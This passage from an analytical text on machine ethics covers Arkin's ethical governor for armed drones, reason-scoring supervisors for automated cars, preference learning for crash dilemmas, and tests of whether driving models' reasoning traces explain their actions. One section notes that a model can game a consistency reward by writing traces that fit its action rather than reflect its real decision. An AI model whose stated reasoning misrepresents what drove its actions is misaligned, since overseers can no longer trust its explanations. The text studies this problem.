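1. It gathers the available evidence about the situation and puts it into logical form.
2. It tests the proposal against its constraints, some of which are prohibitions and some obligations. If the proposal violates a single prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled, the governor refuses permission.
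3. If the proposal passes, the governor estimates the collateral damage. It searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to destroy the target while doing the least harm to civilians and their property.
4. It either permits the attack or replaces it with a "null response", meaning that the weapon does not fire.

Arkin and colleagues specify that when the governor intervenes, it must also tell the operator which constraint the attack might have broken and notify the planner so that it can prepare a different tactic or mission.

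Suppose a drone's planner proposes an attack on armed men standing in a hospital courtyard. If the constraints prohibit attacks on hospitals, the governor blocks the attack at the second step, however valuable the target is. If the same men are on an open road near a farmhouse, no prohibition applies, and the governor searches for a smaller weapon or a different angle that would spare the farmhouse. The governor therefore applies deontological limits first and compares consequences only among the attacks that remain.

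The third step falls short of a full proportionality test because the least harmful way to attack a target may still kill too many civilians for the military advantage gained. The governor therefore also needs a limit above which it blocks the attack. The law gives no number for this limit, so someone has to decide how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify.

The null response makes a veto workable for a weapon. A drone that holds its fire can keep flying, and it has not attacked anyone unlawfully. But people can still die if it holds fire, because the fighters it spares may kill the soldiers or civilians it was protecting. A consequentialist would count those deaths, but they affect the governor's decision only if someone has written an obligation to protect those people into its constraints.

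Arkin and colleagues built a prototype and demonstrated it in simulated scenarios. The demonstration showed that engineers can write some of the rules of war as constraints and that a program can use them to withhold fire. It did not test whether a drone could recognise situations where the rules apply, because the scenarios gave the governor this information in advance. Dennis and Fisher report that the researchers called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of the work. Arkin later told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the design.

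### Telling combatants from civilians

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the assumption hides the harder problem of telling combatants from civilians, which the weapon must do before it can apply the governor's rules. The law complicates this with exceptions. An army may capture unarmed soldiers but must then protect them, and civilians who take part in hostilities become legitimate targets. Even people find these distinctions extremely difficult in wars where fighters wear no uniform. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or repairing a pipe, and no list of visible features is enough to tell which.

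A calculation with invented numbers shows how errors in this first step affect the result. Suppose a drone observes 1,000 adults, 20 of whom are fighters, and its software classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It will identify 19 of the fighters but also label 49 of the 980 civilians as fighters. A governor that then applied the rule "attack only combatants" without error would treat 68 people as lawful targets, and 49 of them would be civilians.

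Arkin accepts that identifying a legitimate target is hard in the fog of war, but points out that it is hard for soldiers too. He expects that future robots may do it better than people, despite the present state of the technology. He also argues that soldiers under combat stress sometimes use violence without restraint, and he designed the governor to make robots behave better than that. According to its publisher, Routledge, his book on the subject examines why soldiers fail ethically in battle and treats robots that outperform them as a realistic prospect.

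This reply addresses deliberate wrongful killings, whereas Spiegel worries about mistaken ones. A governor could prevent a soldier's revenge shooting of a prisoner because the soldier knows the man is a prisoner, but it detects no violation when its drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter. Whether armed robots would kill fewer civilians overall depends on how many wrongful deaths result from rage rather than mistakes, and on whether the machines would make fewer mistakes. The 2009 prototype provides no evidence on either question. Spiegel concedes that robots might one day be statistically better soldiers, since software already classifies some medical images better than most experts do, but she asks whether it would be better to use AI to abolish war.

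The argument from stress also supports systems that are not fully autonomous. A governor that could block a soldier's own weapon would restrain an enraged soldier without letting a machine select targets. Arkin seems to have had a similar use in mind, since he told Hyman the system would message military lawyers, which he hoped would deter soldiers from illegal attacks.

Governments have focused on the role of people rather than the design of governors. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, Arkin defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack a selected target "without human initiation nor confirmation", although a person still assigns the mission. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit such weapons. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",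 but does not specify which levels are appropriate, so a person need not approve every attack.

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal weapons that function without human control. Later that year, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in 2026. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

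### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is an idea from the debate about weapons that researchers have since applied to cars. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) attributes the idea to the worry that an autonomous weapon might kill civilians and leave nobody responsible. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it in general terms, with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires that someone who understands the system can be held responsible for what it does.

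This definition does not require a person to hold the steering wheel or approve each manoeuvre. A car with nobody at the controls could satisfy the tracking condition if it responded properly to the reasons of its passengers, the people around it and the authorities that make the traffic rules. Even with an alert driver, a car could fail the condition if its software did not respond to relevant reasons. "Reasons" here means considerations that justify an action, such as a cyclist's safety, rather than whatever motivates someone.

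The Delft group's example comes from a real case in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal, while a human driver crossed the line and passed. The Tesla obeyed the policymaker's rule, but it followed the cyclist closely and delayed the people inside the car.

### A supervisor that scores reasons

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns the tracking condition into a supervisor for this situation. At every time step, the supervisor scores how well the car's behaviour satisfies each of three parties' reasons, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully satisfied. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the cyclist wants safety and comfort, and the driver (the person in the self-driving car) wants to save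 time.

| Score | Equals 1 when | Otherwise equals |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | the car is on its own side of the centre line | e^(−0.2x), where x is how many metres it is over the line |
| Cyclist's safety | the car is more than 8 m away | e^(−0.2(8 − d)), where d is the distance in metres |
| Cyclist's comfort | the car is more than 8 m away or has spent less than 5 seconds closer than that | e^(−0.2(t − 5)), where t is the time spent within 8 m |
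| Driver | the car is more than 12 m from the cyclist or has spent less than 10 seconds closer than that | e^(−0.2(t − 10)), where t is the time spent within 12 m |

The cyclist's overall score is the safety score multiplied by the comfort score. The safety formula in the supervision paper has its sign reversed, which would produce scores above 1, but a companion paper by the same group has the correct sign. The researchers took the distances and times from studies of how cyclists and drivers behave, and chose an exponential curve because people's sense of risk tends to change quickly past a certain point.

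If any party's score falls below 0.7, the supervisor makes the planner search for a new trajectory. The planner normally treats the oncoming lane almost like an obstacle by giving it a very high penalty. During the new search, it can temporarily lower that penalty and look for a path that crosses the line.

The researchers simulated the same journey with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car followed the cyclist to the end of the road in 35 seconds, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the cyclist's score rose and fell but declined overall, and the driver's score dropped almost to zero. With the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds until the driver's score fell below 0.7. The planner then produced a path across the centre line, and the car passed, returned to its lane and finished in 18 seconds. The policymaker's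 and cyclist's scores fell during the pass, and all three scores returned to 1 afterwards.

The simulation shows that the trigger works and that engineers can add it to an existing planner, but not that overtaking was the right response. Suryana and colleagues say that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between reasons, and that their paper does not cover how the planner should choose among alternatives. The supervisor also does not assess whether it is safe to pass when traffic is approaching or a hill blocks the view. It has no score for an oncoming driver, so that driver's safety depends entirely on the planner's ordinary collision avoidance.

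Under the paper's formulas, the cyclist's safety score is below the 0.7 threshold whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, so no ordinary overtaking manoeuvre keeps it high enough. If the car passes at 1.5 metres, the score is at most 0.27. Following closely also fails, because the driver's score drops below 0.7 after 11.8 seconds. (The paper reports the trigger at 11.5 seconds, slightly earlier than its formula allows.) The paper's formal problem statement requires every score to stay above its threshold at all times, which is possible here only if the car stays more than 12 metres behind the cyclist. At that distance, everyone's score is 1 even if the car never gets past, because the driver's formula measures time spent close to the cyclist, not time lost.

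In the simulation, the car completed its pass even though the cyclist's score had dropped. A supervisor that required a new plan at that moment could make the car abandon the pass while in the oncoming lane. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the car's position and speed when a score drops affect whether it can carry out a new plan.

### Choosing among the alternatives

The group's companion paper, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, takes up the choice that the trigger leaves open. It averages each party's score over a whole trajectory and combines the averages:

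S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the average scores of the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, and the weights w₁ to w₃ add to 1. A party with several reasons can have a separate weight for each, though in the example each party has only one. B is a "balance function" that penalises unequal weights, because a system that gives someone's reasons no weight would violate the tracking condition.

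In the test, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road 7 metres wide with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, passing with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the driver strong priority also favoured the small gap, while giving the cyclist priority favoured the large gap and giving the policymaker priority favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could switch the choice abruptly from one trajectory to another.

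It is surprising that a method designed to respect everyone's reasons should choose the closest pass. The shape of the scores probably explains it. Using the 8-metre distance from the supervision paper, compare two moments during a pass, one with the car 0.5 metres from the cyclist and one with it a metre further out:

| | 0.5 m from the cyclist, 0.5 m over the line | 1.5 m from the cyclist, 1.5 m over the line |
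|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's safety | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Policymaker | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Average of the two | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The extra metre could prevent a serious injury, but it raises the cyclist's score by only 0.05 and lowers the policymaker's by 0.16. The cyclist's score is already so low at these distances that it barely differs between a considerate pass and a dangerous one. Averaging over the trajectory further reduces the effect of the danger on the score, because the very close pass lasts only two of the journey's 18 seconds. A score that fell steeply below 1.5 metres, and a rule that used each party's worst moment instead of the average, would probably change the winner.

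The balance function, B, does not correct this, because for any given set of weights it has the same value for all four trajectories. It raises or lowers their scores together and cannot change their order. If one party has a weight of zero, B is zero, every trajectory scores zero, and the method cannot choose between them. A designer can use B to detect that the weights neglect someone, but B cannot make the car give that person greater priority. Suryana and colleagues are therefore mistaken to suggest that designers may sometimes need to adjust B to change the decision. The paper also miscalculates B in its example with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, reporting 0.487 when the printed formula gives 0.404. The error comes from leaving out one of the formula's denominators.

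Suryana and colleagues say the method does not endorse breaking the law and only reveals tensions between people's reasons. They concede that a police officer might regard crossing a solid line as simply illegal, whereas the policymaker's score treats it as a matter of degree. Even a car 3.5 metres over the line, a full lane's width, gets a policymaker's score of 0.5.

The example makes the disagreement easier to examine because it shows which party loses under each trajectory. But the car satisfies the tracking condition only if the formulas represent people's reasons correctly, which the researchers assume. The scores also cannot show whether the car satisfies the tracing condition, because they do not identify anyone who would be responsible for its choice.

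### What experts think the car should do

For the interview study, Suryana, Calvert and their co-authors contacted 35 experts on automated vehicles and interviewed 18 of them about which reasons should count. Twelve came from universities and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, safety, psychology, ethics and law.

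The first questions were general, such as what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. From the answers, the researchers identified 13 kinds of reason:

- **Law and society:** compliance with traffic rules, social legitimacy, fairness, adaptation to local customs, public acceptance and environmental responsibility.
- **The drive itself:** safety, efficiency, comfort and clear interaction with other road users.
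- **Shared control between car and driver:** constant monitoring of the road, allowance for drivers' limited attention, and enough warning before the car hands control back.

Suryana and colleagues also sorted the reasons by level, from broad moral norms, through planning a journey and interacting with traffic, to braking and steering. A reason can belong to several levels. Fairness, for example, could mean that safety features should not be reserved for people who can afford expensive cars, or that a car should protect vulnerable people when it merges. Several experts regarded obedience to traffic rules as a moral baseline, while one would let a car depart from the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when that was safer. That expert still wanted the car to follow the rules at roundabouts, even where local drivers ignore them.

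The experts then watched a video of one version of the solid-line case. In it, a passenger will reach an important meeting on time if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half that speed on a road with a double solid line. The oncoming lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is visible.

Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who predicted that it would pass gave a wider range of reasons, and several of them expected the human driver to take over and pass. At least six experts also thought the car should pass, because waiting would hold up traffic, frustrate the passengers and stress the cyclist. Only one said it should stay behind, and he or she was the only participant who specialised in the legal side of automated vehicles.

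The researchers asked what the people in the video would do next and why, so the answers are not a vote on the right action. The second count includes only the experts who volunteered an opinion about what should happen. The experts also made different assumptions. One relied on a British rule that lets drivers cross the line to pass a very slow cyclist, and others assumed that a driver could take over, which is impossible in a driverless taxi. The paper is inconsistent about at least one participant, listing them among those in favour of passing and later describing them as an advocate of strict obedience to rules.

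The researchers derived three guidelines from the interviews. The car must always put safety first. If strictly obeying the law would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should take the practical course, provided that safety is "fully maintained". The car should obey the law by default, and may depart from it only within limits and when following the rule would conflict with a more important value.

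These guidelines permit much more than the traffic-law proposal of D'Amato and colleagues, which allows a car to break an explicit rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. They also depend heavily on the words "fully maintained". Crossing into the oncoming lane almost always adds some risk, so a literal reading would forbid nearly every illegal pass. One of the experts similarly observed that a car required to avoid all risk might never move. The guidelines therefore need a figure for how much extra risk is acceptable, which the study does not supply.

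The guidelines also conflict with the group's scoring method. The experts put safety above everything else, but the scoring method with equal weights lets gains for the driver and the policymaker outweigh danger to the cyclist. A supervisor that followed the experts would first reject every trajectory that passed too close to the cyclist or endangered oncoming traffic, then compare the rest on time, comfort and the law. The researchers could use the supervision paper's thresholds to do this if they added a score for oncoming drivers and reset the cyclist's safety score so that a pass at a comfortable distance counted as acceptable.

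## Learned moral judgement and reasons stated in words

Rulebooks, risk weights and supervisors all require someone to write down duties or numbers in advance. Some designers who doubt that anyone can do this well have tried to make the machine learn moral preferences from people's choices. Others use language models, which are trained on large amounts of human writing and can state reasons in ordinary sentences. These methods avoid much of the work of writing rules, but they make it harder to tell what the machine has learned and whether its stated reasons are the real ones.

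### Learning a preference from pairs of outcomes

Most people would struggle to put a number on how bad a crash is, but they can usually say which of two crashes is worse. Preference learning relies on this. Researchers show someone two outcomes of the same situation, such as a car that brakes in its lane and a car that swerves, and record which one the person prefers. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each outcome a score R. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

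P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The model predicts that people will choose A 50% of the time if A and B have equal scores, 73% if A's score is 1 higher, and 95% if it is 3 higher. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so a score does not measure an amount of harm.

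Engineers then train a policy, the software that picks an action in each situation. The policy tries actions, the reward model scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to train chatbots.

If half the raters firmly prefer braking and the other half firmly prefer swerving, the formula gives the two outcomes equal scores, just as it would if all the raters were indifferent. After training, the vehicle no longer needs the reward model and carries only the policy. By Moor's definition, the policy is probably an implicit ethical agent, because it reflects people's moral preferences without representing a principle that an investigator could look up.

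### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues applied this method to crash dilemmas in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026). Their component takes over from a car's ordinary software when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

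A written codebook defined the correct action under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, which meant swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course. Separately, two people from a college population, neither trained in ethics, compared pairs of outcomes, and their choices were used to train the reward model.

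The researchers compared two ways of training the policy. With full human feedback, a learned reward model supplied 70% of the policy's reward and fixed safety terms supplied the other 30%. With direct supervision, they removed the reward model and calculated the reward from the scenario itself.

The policy trained on human feedback chose the correct action under the utilitarian codebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Direct supervision reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the policy learned this preference faithfully.

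Their results give only weak support for this conclusion. The policy never swerved left in any of the 200 scenarios, though it did swerve right. Neither admiration for self-sacrifice nor reluctance to act explains why people would object to swerving left but not right. A program that always swerved left would have been right in half of the scenarios, which is better than the trained policy did. The utilitarian label also counts only pedestrians, so a car that endangered its passengers to spare pedestrians should have matched the label. The researchers attribute part of the result to a reward model that overfitted noise in the raters' choices, but this overfitting could account for most of it.

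The comparison between the configurations is also uneven. The 90.3% figure cannot be a score on the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%. It appears to be the highest point of a training curve. The researchers acknowledge that two raters are too few to represent people in general, and that they kept no statistics on how often the people applying the codebook agreed.

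In the Kantian condition, the policy learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat this only as a check that the training software worked, since a program that ignored the scenario would do equally well.

The study raises the question of whether to correct the raters or the theory when the raters' choices conflict with the theory that the designers meant to teach. Anyone using this method has to answer it, and the reward model cannot settle it because it learns the raters' mistakes and their considered judgements in the same way.

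### Learning reasons from feedback

In the Saarland University master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) proposes a learner that acquires reasons instead of scores. In the thesis's example, a robot must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People walking on the bridge sometimes fall into the water and drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can also knock people off by colliding with them.

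The robot represents its reasons as default rules, which hold unless a rule with higher priority defeats them:

- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

A delivery robot does not need to start with moral rules, because it can learn them from feedback. If it carries on with its delivery while someone drowns, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds a rule to that effect. The judge could be a group of people affected by the system, though in the prototype it is a program that simulates their feedback. The judge's feedback also teaches the robot which rule has priority when two conflict, as when someone is blocking a bridge and the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing past.

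Separate modules turn these obligations into movement. The duty not to push is a constraint, so a shield can block any action that would violate it. The duty to rescue is a task, which the robot has to learn to do through practice.

Like the drone's ethical policy, the result is a few principles in order of priority, but the machine learns both the principles and their order from individual cases. After each correction, a person can read which rule changed, which is impossible with a reward model. The changed rule then applies wherever the same facts hold. Dargasz reports that the prototype learned to reason from feedback in simulated bridge worlds and acted on the obligations it inferred.

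But the rules treat each fact as true or false, whereas a drone above a garden can only estimate the probability that someone is there. Dargasz discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem. The rules can also be wrong if the judge is wrong. Dargasz suggests that a robot that has learned to put rescue first, and so pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, is arguably reasoning soundly. Yet the water is just as dangerous for the person it pushes. Anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would say the robot had learned the wrong priority, but they could at least find that priority in its rules and ask the judge to correct it.

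### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to state reasons

Some driving systems now generate reasons in full sentences. They are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and text as input and produce both text and movement. The text a model generates before or while choosing an action is its reasoning trace. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a prominent example.

The model learned to write traces from a dataset called Chain of Causation, which contains 700,000 video segments. Human annotators and language models labelled them in much the same way:

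1. They start with a clip in which the recorded car makes a clear driving decision, and find the moment just before its behaviour changes, typically half a second earlier.
2. They look at the two seconds before that moment and list whatever might influence the decision, such as a pedestrian, a red light or a blocked lane.
3. They look at the following six seconds to see what the car did, and choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list.
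4. They write a short explanation that links the decision to its causes.

Separating the second and third steps stops annotators from citing causes that the driver could not yet have seen. People labelled about a tenth of the data, with a second annotator checking each example, and language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so the traces are an observer's explanations. The model therefore learns to write plausible explanations that may not match what the driver had in mind.

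When it drives, the model processes the images and the car's recent motion and writes its trace. A separate decoder then generates a trajectory for the next six seconds. It starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in a few steps, using the model's internal representation of the images, the motion and the trace. The trace can therefore influence the trajectory, but the decoder can also use the images directly. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds. Writing the trace takes 70 of those, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre.

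### Rewarding consistency

At first the model only imitated the dataset, and its traces and trajectories often disagreed. In one example, the trace described stopping at a stop sign and then moving off, but in the planned trajectory the car never moved off. NVIDIA's researchers therefore continued training the model with rewards. Another AI model graded each trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation. To check that trace and trajectory agreed, a program converted the trajectory into simple actions such as "steer left" or "stop" and compared them with the behaviour described in the trace. This second reward was 1 if they matched in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A third reward covered the quality and safety of the trajectory.

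| Training | Grade of trace | Consistency | Average distance from recorded path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reward for the trace | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + rewards for trace and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| + rewards for trace, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasoning traces made the explanations better but less consistent with what the car did. Adding the consistency reward reversed the drop in consistency. But a model can earn that reward either by making the trajectory follow the trace or by writing a trace that fits the trajectory it was going to produce anyway, and the score can't be used to tell which happened.

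Learning to write traces also improved the driving. In difficult situations, the best of the model's six predicted trajectories was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained without traces. A version that output only its manoeuvre, without reasons, reached 0.93 metres, about half of the gain. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model left the drivable area in 11% of runs, compared with 17% without traces. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction, but each figure has a margin of 2 to 3 percentage points, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

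### Driving reasons and moral reasons

The reasons in Alpamayo-R1's traces are about driving. The fixed list of decisions includes yielding to pedestrians and emergency vehicles, stopping at a red light and briefly crossing a lane line to give an obstacle more room. The possible causes include cyclists, lane markings and signs. Many of these decisions and causes matter morally, and "yield to the pedestrian" describes what a considerate driver would do. But the format has no way to record a duty that the car overrides, the harm another action might have caused, or why one person's safety counts for more than another's time.

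In the solid-line case, a trace might explain that the car is moving left to leave more room for the cyclist, without explaining why this is better than waiting. The dataset also offers few opportunities to learn that kind of justification, because human annotators removed clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving. They would probably have removed a clip of a car illegally crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through.

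A trace could contain moral reasons if annotators wrote them. The annotators would have to record the options the driver rejected and the duty each would have violated, neither of which is visible in a video of what the driver did.

### Language models that choose landing sites

The drone falling over a suburb needs the common sense that Moor thought machines lacked, and researchers have tried to supply it with language models. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models in a detailed simulated city. Conventional software handles all of the drone's movement. It also finds flat areas below and crops up to five pictures of them. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, ranks the pictures from safest to least safe and explains the order. The drone flies to the top-ranked site, and the model examines a close-up and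 approves or rejects the site.

The instructions require a site to be flat and free of people and obstructions. If no site is perfectly safe, the model must choose the least risky one. The drone's ethical policy ranks people, animals and property, but the instructions do not, so when every site endangers something, the model sets priorities based on what it learned in training.

In two prepared scenes, each with one clear roof and one cluttered roof, GPT-5 landed safely every time. Smaller models did worse. In one scene, GPT-5 nano ranked the clear roof first in only 20% of trials. In the other, it approved the clear roof in only 20% of trials, often because it mistook harmless tiles for an uneven surface.

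The researchers then started the drone from 20 points across the city, using GPT-5. By their own assessment, it landed safely 15 times, always on an open roof. There were five failures:

- Two landings were on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment.
- Two were on highways, one of which already had a vehicle on it.
- Once the drone ran out of attempts and had to land, after the model had rejected a usable roof because of two birds that did not exist. It had mistaken pipes for wildlife.

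In one run, the model chose the same highway to land on round after round. It correctly wrote that traffic might appear, but did not give that danger enough weight to look for another site. Twice a vehicle appeared and the drone had to abandon the landing. It eventually landed during a gap in the traffic.

The bird example shows how hard it can be to classify a stated reason. Ortiz and colleagues write that the model refused to land in order to protect the birds, but the explanation they quote is about the risk of a bird colliding with the drone or flying into its rotors. That is a practical reason and not obviously a moral one.

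Speed is another problem. GPT-5 took 26 seconds on average to answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fastest model, took about 4. Safe landings needed 2.2 rounds on average, with two questions in each, so GPT-5 would take nearly two minutes to answer them all and Gemini about 17 seconds, not counting the flight between sites. GPT-5 would be too slow for a drone with half a minute of controlled descent left. Newer models may be faster, but a drone without power cannot hover while it waits for an answer, as the simulated drone could.

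### Why a readable trace may not explain the action

Moor preferred to test a machine by asking it to justify its decisions. This suits a planner with a rulebook, because the ranking of rules that engineers can read is the one that selects the trajectory. A language model's reasoning trace is not guaranteed to show what selected the trajectory. Suppose a car slows down and its trace mentions a pedestrian. The trace matches the trajectory whether the model slowed for the pedestrian or because the car ahead braked.

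Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Training a model to write reasoning traces can improve its driving even if the traces are unfaithful, for example because practice in describing causes makes it better at detecting them. A consistency score, which measures whether traces agree with actions, can reveal unfaithful traces but cannot show that a trace is faithful, because the model may have computed the same action by another route.

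Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by changing the trace while keeping the images the same, then checking whether the trajectory changes too. If they change "keep lane" to "turn right" and the car still plans to go straight, the words were not controlling it. They can also edit the images. If the trace gives a fallen tree as the reason for changing lanes, the car should stay in its lane once they remove the tree.

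### What the intervention tests found

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran both kinds of test on four driving models. They deleted the models' reasoning traces, replaced them with meaningless characters, or altered the stated decision. Any change of wording might slightly affect a model's behaviour, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the camera input.

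The table shows how far the planned trajectory moved on average, in metres. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes from the others.

| Model | Trace deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA reacted more when the text was removed than when its meaning changed. Telling ORION to do something different had no more effect than rewording the original text. Alpamayo-1.5, a later NVIDIA model, responded to meaning, but even the strongest edit moved its trajectory only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting its reasoning trace had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. The model seems to plan much the same trajectory without its stated reasons, although false reasons can send it off course.

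Camera blanking is a harsh comparison because it removes nearly all the information the car needs to drive. The edited traces also contradicted the images. If a trace describes a clear road but the cameras show a pedestrian, a safe car should ignore the trace. A perfectly faithful model, which would always act on its trace, could be dangerous if the trace were wrong. The test is therefore a fair measure of whether the text explains the action, but a poor measure of safety.

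Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited traces with the side on which the trajectory ended. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its trace in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance. The measure may understate how well the Alpamayo models' trajectories match their traces, which often describe a small nudge around an obstacle. A car that moved left around a truck and then returned to its lane could finish on either side of where it started. Still, relying on a single test could mislead, because AutoVLA's trace predicted its direction well even though editing the trace had little effect.

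The tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had not received NVIDIA's consistency training, so its result does not contradict the improvement from 0.62 to 0.85. But Alpamayo-1.5 had received reinforcement learning, and its stated directions were no more reliable than Alpamayo-R1's.

When the researchers edited out the object that a model had named as important, the new reasoning trace never treated it as still there, so the traces depended on the scene. But the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre stated in the new trace. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed from nudging right to nudging left while its trajectory stayed about the same.

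Foutter and colleagues reached a compatible result by another method. An annotator compared the reasoning traces of two versions of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 scenes. The later version often predicted better trajectories even where its trace was no better or was worse.

The researchers then trained a critic to check whether each trace matched the scene, whether its steps were consistent with each other, and whether the trajectory matched the stated reason. Using the critic's score as a reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over training for agreement between trace and action, and by 18% over training on trajectory error alone. When they added rare hazards to scenes or removed them, the model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model. This second result is better evidence because the researchers changed the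 supposed cause. They accept that a model could pass every consistency check and still choose its action without using the trace.

Some models do depend on their reasoning traces. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From* (2026) reports navigation tests in which researchers kept a trace's description of the scene but made its conclusion wrong. The model's decisions became worse, which suggests they followed the altered reasoning. How faithfully a trace reflects the model's decision-making therefore varies with the model and the task, so a crash investigator would have to test the particular system involved.

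### Correct answers and consistent answers

Another way to test a driving model is to ask it questions. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about what is affecting the car in real street scenes, or what would affect it if something changed. At a junction, for example, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds. A pedestrian beside the crossing has no effect yet but would if she stepped out, and a parked car has none at all.

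The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models fine-tuned for driving scored 2 to 34 percentage points below the general-purpose models they were built on. Across models, accuracy on the questions was uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting how the car should move if the scene changed. With so few models, only a strong correlation could have been detected, but the result does not support the idea that models that explain a scene well also drive well in it.

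These questions have correct answers about cause and effect, but a dilemma may have no agreed answer. A more suitable test for dilemmas is whether a model gives the same answer when only the description changes. In the solid-line case, one version could describe the car as giving a cyclist more room and another as breaking the law to save time. If the speeds, distances and visibility are identical, a model that passes the cyclist in one version and waits in the other is responding to the wording. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that people are also sensitive to how a question is worded.

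Ortiz and colleagues ran a visual version of this test by varying how much of the area around each roof the picture showed. GPT-5 chose the clear roof every time. InternVL 2.5, a smaller model that can run on local hardware, chose it in every trial when the picture included an extra margin of 20% or 30%, but in none at 40%. The roofs were the same in every trial, yet at 40% InternVL described the clear one as covered in objects.

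## Who sets the priorities: the public, experts or the law

Someone has to choose the order of the rules in a rulebook, the weights in a risk planner, and the people whose judgements a learned system is trained on. Dennis and Fisher wrote their drone's landing priorities themselves, Geisslinger took his weights from an online survey, and Mbrice and colleagues trained their car on the choices of two people. For vehicles in public service, the priorities could come from the public, experts, legislators or each vehicle's owner.

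### The Moral Machine

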